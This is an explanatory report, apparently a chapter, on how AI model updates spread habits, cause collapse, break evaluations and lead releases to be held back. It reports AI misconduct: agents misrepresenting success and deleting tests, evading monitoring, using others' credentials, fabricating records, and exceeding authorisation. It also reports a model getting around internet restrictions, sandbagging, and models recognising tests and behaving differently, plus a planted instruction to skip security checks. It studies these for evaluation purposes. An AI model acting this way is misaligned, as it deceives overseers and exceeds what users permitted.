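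A reward can also carry a habit into later versions. The thumbs-up signal had done this with flattery in April 2025, and another example began that autumn. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

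Those increases did not seem alarming, because the words were still uncommon and mentioning goblins in metaphors does little harm. OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This time, the company traced many of the mentions to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt to make the model act as a playful and wise mentor.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. The system prompt partly explained this, but goblins had also become more common from one version to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also involved.

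OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. They could still have been much rarer there. But the behavior had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it, so retiring the personality could not remove it completely.

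OpenAI also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so each new model could learn the habit by imitation, even without a reward for it. The company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

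In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Goblins became more common again in that version, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of them.

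OpenAI has good evidence that the reward played a role, because it compared outputs for the same task and tracked the habit during training. The role of the reused outputs is less certain. The examples mentioning goblins in the data could have passed the habit to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI does not report training two otherwise identical models, one with those examples and one without, to measure how much of the increase they caused.

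The goblins were also unusually easy to find, since anyone can search for a word. A slight tendency to overstate confidence, or to discourage people from seeking a second opinion, could spread in the same way and would be harder to find and much more harmful.

A fault can also survive outside the weights. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that rewrites the instructions of its own coding agent. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the system's benchmark that led it to add an instruction to skip a standard security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

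### A rare habit from one version to the next

A simple calculation shows how reused output can amplify a habit. Suppose a developer trains each new version on a mixture of human writing and the previous version's output:

next share = m × g × current share + (1 − m) × b

Here, m is the fraction of the training data that comes from the model, and b is the share of human examples that contain the habit. The factor g measures over-selection. If g is 3, the habit is three times as common in the outputs the developer keeps for training as in the model's outputs overall.

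In this invented case, half of the data comes from the model (m = 0.5), g is 3, and the habit starts at its human rate of 0.1%. The first update gives 0.5 × 3 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.2%. The table compares this with a milder over-selection of 1.5:

| Updates | g = 3 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.125% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.144% |
| 3 | 0.575% | 0.158% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 0.194% |

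The difference depends on m × g. When this product is above 1, as in the first case (1.5), the model's contribution grows with each update. When it is below 1, as in the second (0.75), the share settles at:

(1 − m) × b / (1 − m × g)

In the second case, the habit levels off at 0.05% / 0.25 = 0.2%, twice the human rate. A habit can still be a problem after it levels off. If the developer kept g at 3 but cut the model's share of the data to 30%, the product would be 0.9 and the habit would eventually level off at 0.7%, seven times the human rate.

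The calculation assumes that each version reproduces the habit exactly as often as it appears in its training data, that m, g and b stay the same, and that the model-written examples are unfiltered and come only from the previous version. The formula works only while the habit is rare, because g has to fall as the share approaches 100%. It also leaves out any direct reward for the habit during reinforcement learning, so it can't reproduce OpenAI's figures.

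It does show how a late discovery delays recovery. If the team finds the cause when the habit is at 0.35%, but the next version has already trained on the old mixture, that version will still reach 0.575%. If the team then filters the model's outputs well enough to reduce g to 0.6, the next two versions fall to about 0.22% and then 0.12%, which is close to the human rate.

### When models learn from other models' output

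Training on generated data can also make features disappear. In the same formula, suppose all the data comes from the previous version (m = 1) and the developer's selection slightly disfavours a rare but useful kind of answer (g = 0.8). The share of such answers falls from 0.1% to about 0.01% after ten updates. If half of the data is still human writing, the share settles at about 0.083%, because the human writing brings some of those answers back with each update.

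Rare material can vanish even without biased selection. If a model produces something in one of every 1,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 of its documents has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample may stop producing it, and later versions then have nothing to learn it from. A larger sample makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it over many rounds of retraining.

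Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes how a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses the original data distribution, until it produces uniform and often meaningless text.

The main reply was that developers rarely throw away their original data. Keeping it and adding each generation's output can produce very different results from replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews a proof that accumulating data stops the error from growing without limit in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. It also cites researchers who argue that accumulation only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh human data as well as the original collection.

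The case in which synthetic data fully replaces human data is less controversial. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable there. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version for data that follow a normal distribution. After T generations, the expected distance between the original distribution and the model's is at least:

1 − exp(−T² × d / (128π × n))

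Here, d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the smallest sample size. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With invented values of 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this minimum is about 0.0025 after ten generations and 0.22 after 100. The true distance may be much larger, but the proof alone doesn't imply that a product will fail after a few updates. The proof also doesn't apply if the developer keeps some real data, and *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1% changes the result.

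That seems incompatible with a result described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of collapse. Some researchers use the word for a model that has become useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead uses it for a model that does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

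For example, a hypothetical model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5% as the developer collects more natural data. If some of the data is synthetic, the rate stops falling at 6%. By the stricter definition, the model has then collapsed, although it is still better than when it started and its users might notice nothing wrong.

By 2026, developers were already using synthetic data widely, so the practical question was how to use it safely. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists several remedies, including keeping real data, correcting the output between generations and training only on answers that pass a check. The last works best where a computer can verify an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. All the remedies assume that the developer controls the training process, knows which model produced the text, or has labels for it. A developer that collects text from the web may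 have none of these advantages, because chatbots will have written some of the text that appears human.

A correctness check also wouldn't have stopped the goblins, since a correct solution can contain one. For a commercial chatbot, such selective inheritance is probably a more immediate hazard than complete collapse, because most of the chatbot's data and scores can look normal while one reward or filter favours a habit that nobody has thought to measure.

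## September 2025 to December 2026: Changing the tests after a fault is missed

An update can make a deployed model perform worse even without retraining. In August 2025, and again in spring 2026, customers of Anthropic complained that its Claude models had got worse. Both times, the cause was a change to the software, settings or instructions around the models. Anthropic's evaluations had missed most of the decline, so the company changed the evaluations.

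### The serving faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs in its serving software. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

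The harm was uneven because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while the rest saw nothing unusual.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so a few users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This bug was older, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

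Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had released changes to small groups first, but it gives several reasons why this was not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show no change. The evaluations were also noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

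The timing of a test can determine whether it detects a misrouting fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a team sends 500 questions through the public service, and that a misrouted question is 50 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about four questions are affected and the score falls by 0.4 points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. At 16%, about 80 questions are affected and the score falls by eight points. A team that tested on 28 August and not again until the following week could have missed the period when misrouting was most frequent.

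Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and added a check for out-of-place characters to its release process.

### A length limit that passed weeks of tests

The complaints of spring 2026 also had three causes, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests were apparently right about the direction of the change, but Anthropic misjudged whether its customers cared more about better results or shorter waits. It reversed the change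 on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its approach. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed.

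The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it on 16 April with the new model Claude Opus 4.7, after finding no regressions in several weeks of internal tests. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

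A drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, but this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic does not report how many tasks the evaluation contained. Reliably detecting a drop of about three points usually takes hundreds of shared prompts.

Customers had found some of the evidence themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code right away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic did not confirm every claim in her report. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The objection is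 fair, because those results were measured on a version of the product that customers no longer have.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More employees will use the same version as the public. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

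### Two models and two tests

Better tests make the next score harder to compare with the last one. In an invented example, a developer's old model scored 90 on the old test. The developer then introduces a new model and a new test together, and the new model scores 84. This looks like a fall of six points, but the developer has compared two different models on two different tests. Running each model on both tests gives the full picture:

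| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 90 | 80 |
| **New model** | 91 | 84 |

The new model is better on both tests, by one point on the old and four on the new. The apparent fall combines the improvement in the model with the greater difficulty of the test:

84 − 90 = (84 − 80) + (80 − 90) = 4 − 10 = −6

Neither one point nor four is the single correct measure of the improvement. On the old test, the old model made ten errors per 100 questions, which left little room to improve, and the new model made nine. On the new test, the old model made 20 errors per 100 questions and the new model made 16. The new test may also contain more of the tasks that the update was designed to help with.

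When OpenAI introduced a test of how well its models follow its published rules for model behaviour, it ran the test on earlier models as well as recent ones. It found 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 87% would have been hard to interpret without the older results, which show that it is a large gain over GPT-4o and possibly a small loss since GPT-5 Thinking.

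Sometimes nobody can run the old model again. Customers lose access when the provider withdraws it. The developer may keep the weights, but the old version also depended on a system prompt, settings, filters and serving software, and possibly on particular hardware. One of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. A team testing exactly what its customers had used that month would have had to reproduce those conditions too.

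Without the old model, the developer in the example could still give the old test to the new model and compare the result with the old model's recorded score of 90. It would learn that the new model did no worse on that test, but not whether the new model's failures on the new test were regressions or old faults that nobody had measured. This affects the decision to roll back, which would help if the old model would have failed 8% of the new questions but make things worse if it would have failed 20%.

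If a new test uses the same prompts and changes only the marking, the developer can mark saved answers again. Saved answers don't help if the test uses new prompts or a simulated user who responds to what the model writes.

### Graders revise their criteria

A test can also change without anyone deciding to replace it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that turns people's standards into automatic checks. Some checks are short programs, and others are instructions to a language model that grades the outputs. People mark a sample of outputs by hand, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match their marks.

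Shankar and colleagues found that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading outputs also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so people could not have written them all in advance. The researchers call this criteria drift.

Suppose a team marks 100 answers from its old version and passes 80. A month later, the same people mark 100 answers from the new version. They notice that some answers put an important warning at the end, start failing answers for this, and pass 76. By the stricter standard, only 70 of the old answers would have passed. The recorded score falls by four points, although the new version is six points better when both are marked by the stricter standard.

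The team could mix the two sets, hide which version wrote each answer, and mark all 200 by the revised standard. This doubles the marking and must be repeated whenever the standard changes. Using a language model as the grader keeps the written criteria the same, but how it applies them may still change. The earlier study of relevance judgments found that replacing the grading model with a newer version can change the verdicts.

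Developers are often right to revise their criteria, because people cannot foresee every fault. OpenAI did so in 2026 with an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in the newsletter thezvi, limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. Tests built this way are well suited to preventing a repeat of the same fault, but a later model may fail differently.

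### A test becomes a target

A developer that uses one test to choose among many candidates will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Suppose a team has ten equally good candidates, and each score has a standard error of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors, or three points, above the true value, and the team will announce an improvement that does not exist. The effect is smaller if all ten candidates answer the same questions, because some of the luck then affects every score equally.

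*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, let a small group of providers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half.

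The size of that gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ. If one variant really is better, choosing it is sensible and part of the gain is real. The researchers' experiments on the live site are more persuasive because they showed that submitting several variants could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

Selection also happens inside companies. OpenAI chose the April 2025 GPT-4o update from many candidates partly by their scores, so the chosen candidate's scores were probably a little too high.

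The effect of luck on a score tends to disappear when a team repeats the test with new questions of the same kind, but a model's adaptation to the test is harder to detect. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may fit the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena too closely. More votes would not lower such a model's high score, and only a different kind of test would show the weakness.

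Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions and their marking are any good.

### Correct answers that fail the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. In each task, a model has to change a project's code so that automatic tests pass. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after trying to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench, and AI companies soon used it widely to demonstrate progress.

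In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning the benchmark. The company had audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the rate among the other 362 is presumably lower.

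The Decoder reports that OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2 and rival models from Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the original fixes. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects do not simply cancel out, because a test that accepts only the original programmer's solution is easiest for a model that remembers it. If all 82 faulty tests worked this way, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and higher scores would mainly reflect memory. Some of the tests probably reject only some correct solutions, so 84% is not a strict limit.

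Benchmark faults matter for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes tracking how well models can do software engineering on their own, so a faulty benchmark could make the company misjudge how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, particularly developers of open models. It also reports that OpenAI was building its own non-public tests, which outsiders would find much harder to check. The evidence about faulty tests is still useful because other people can inspect the public tasks.

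OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, moved its public dashboard to this test and explained why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran all the models with the same setup, which makes comparisons fairer.

The replacement benchmark also became outdated quickly. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that the best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had investigated this benchmark as well. The rise could be due to better models, leaked answers or both, and the scores alone do not show which.

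### Models that recognise a test

Even a sound test with secret questions can mislead if a model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks that involved tools.

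The models also guessed "test" too often, and some took the researchers' question as a clue. The study therefore shows that models could recognise tests when asked, but not how often they would suspect one unprompted.

Later models recognise tests more often but don't always say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that only searched the transcripts for these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was declining.

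Anthropic has since used readings of its models' internal activity to look for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings suggested awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

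OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured the effect on behaviour more directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test concerned agents that encounter a warning during a long task, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave better in a test. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

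Success seems to depend more on what a model inferred the test was measuring than on whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick.

That difference could have another cause, such as some cases being both easier to understand and easier to pass. To check, Hsu and Arnesen told the models different things about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. They acknowledge that the test cases only approximately matched real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

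*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the same conclusion for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

Other experiments found that mentioning a test can change behaviour. *WARP* examined web-browsing agents that may encounter malicious instructions on a page. On one of four benchmarks, adding an explicit sign that this was an evaluation reduced the success of attacks by 10.9 points, while adding unrelated text of the same length did not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

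These results may be compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the line that peralice added described a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to naming the objective. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative. Still, developers cannot correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score, because recognising the test made models look better in some cases and worse in others.

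Comparisons between versions are affected too. The two success rates from OpenAI's study can illustrate this, with the simplifying assumption that every attempt involves either the correct guess or the wrong one. An old version that guesses correctly 40% of the time would score about 38%. A new version that behaves the same way after each guess, but guesses correctly 70% of the time, would score about 50%. The test would show a 12-point improvement, although the model's behaviour with real users might not have changed.

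OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats models' ability to recognise tests as a limit on fixed tests. According to Infobae's account of the post, stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next. Comparing two models on two tests assumes that each test presents both models with the same situation, which is no longer quite true if only the newer model recognises the test.

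Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model might deliberately underperform. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it chose not to use it.

### What better tests cost

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on two sets of questions. A fixed set, reused for each version, shows what the update broke. A fresh set covers changed conditions and protects against leaked answers and against choosing a version that scored well by luck. If writing and checking each fresh question takes 20 minutes, 500 take nearly 170 hours per release. The team also has to run the previous version on the fresh questions to know whether a failure is new.

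Abbas and colleagues also propose a drift statistic that needs no correct answers. The team sorts each response by what the system did, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. It then calculates:

D = requests with a different outcome in the new version / all requests tested

In an invented example, a customer-service assistant receives the same 1,000 requests before and after an update:

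| | New version answers | New version passes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version passes to a person** | 30 | 70 |

Both versions pass 100 requests to a person, so the totals show no change. But the outcome changed for 60 requests, so D is 6%. The 30 requests that the assistant now answers by itself might include disputed refunds that the company wanted a person to see.

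Unlike the negative flip rate, D also counts changes for the better. The team can use it to find requests to inspect, but not to judge whether the update is bad. Some outcomes will change by chance, so the team should also run the old version twice and measure how often its outcomes differ. Even if none of the 1,000 outcomes changed, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 30,000 in ten million requests.

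The statistic also misses any change in the content of an answer. It would have shown GPT-4 answering fewer sensitive questions in 2023, but not GPT-4o becoming more flattering in 2025. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many harmful updates the statistic would catch.

Measuring real use avoids artificial situations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set.

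Such evidence arrives only after people have used the model. Two versions also rarely receive the same tasks, so a difference between them may come from the tasks rather than the update. For an uncommon fault, a team using the usual statistical thresholds would need about 3,800 sessions from each version to reliably detect a rise in its rate from 2% to 3%. Collecting and reading these sessions raises the same privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025. Replaying real conversations with a new model lets a developer test it before release, but the developer has to simulate the replies from tools, and a capable model may notice the inconsistencies.

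Continuous tests on live systems can detect faults that begin after a release, such as the traffic change of August 2025. They also use computing power and produce false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 36 in a month. A threshold that allowed one false alarm in 1,000 tests would produce fewer than one a month, but would also miss more small declines.

Another approach is to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to do this or to reduce the effects of recognition: bringing the test closer to real use, keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness. Suppression could shift a score unpredictably in either direction, because it can remove both the guess "this tests my ability" and the guess "this tests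 my limits", which are associated with very different behaviour.

OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such searches can reveal faults that no existing test covers, but they don't measure how common those faults are, because the agents look for the conditions that produce them.

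Outsiders have begun to examine the evaluations themselves. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and investigate how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). The project covers evaluations of post-training, so a routing error or a badly chosen line in a system prompt would probably fall outside it.

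## 2024 to 2026: When an update must be reassessed or held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned for October. Vanguard reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the update improved on earlier models in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about its work.

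Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* relays more of what Jain told the Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. However, it was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with work without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

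Jain described this as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent on a long task may meet a broken link, a missing file and a denied permission. Its user wants it to work around the first two but stop at the third. If training rewards finished tasks and rarely includes a denied permission, the model may learn to work around all three. This explanation is plausible, but the reports don't give the actual cause.

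They also give no scores, and nearly everything in them comes from Jain, so it is hard to say how large the regressions were. The evidence about the predecessor conflicts too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so what "worse than its predecessor" means depends on which test OpenAI used.

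On 22 September, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added results for GPT-6 Astra on the new versions, according to the change log in that model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). It could therefore have compared the two models on the same tests six days later, but the reports don't show whether it did.

### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI did not announce a plan to repair GPT-6.1. According to Reporter.gr, the company intended to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It had just paused training its most advanced models after a different internal model got around restrictions on its internet access.

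GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training with the models' internet access cut off. The reports don't explain whether GPT-6.2 was built on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI repaired the faulty version or replaced it.

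In system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses after finding that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions).

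OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released a version that also reported its work less completely than GPT-6 Astra. The released version's regression may have been much smaller, or better safeguards may have made it tolerable. Without a published limit on such regressions, outsiders can't check whether the two versions had to meet the same standard.

### Assessing each significant version again

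One way to avoid such case-by-case decisions is to require a new assessment of every significant version. Supporters argue that safety evidence applies to the version that was tested, so a developer can't assume it still holds after retraining. However, it is difficult to decide which changes are significant.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The new assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. This requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

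The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes later training by the same developer. Retraining therefore doesn't create a legally new model, but the developer must keep the model's documentation up to date.

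Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This indicative threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power an update uses rather than the update's effect. The insecure-code experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's answers on unrelated subjects would fall far below it.

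The EU's voluntary Code of Practice takes more account of how a model behaves. Its safety chapter, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, applies to models that pose systemic risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer writes a Model Report that explains why these risks are acceptable, and must update it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

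The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, and extra computing power per answer, when they materially change what a model can do or tends to do. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete the new assessment before putting the change on the market. Another example is a discovery that materially undermines earlier evaluations, so a developer might have to reassess an unchanged model after learning that an old test was unreliable.

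California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

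SB 53 leaves these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. They must comply with their frameworks or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes a clear definition enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to choose a narrow or vague one.

The companies' frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, significant changes in deployment, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. GPT-6.1's faults were in honesty and obedience to limits, so the decision to withhold it fits better with OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch than with the framework.

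Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The version in effect since February 2026 relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it is supposed to explain how that model affects the analysis.

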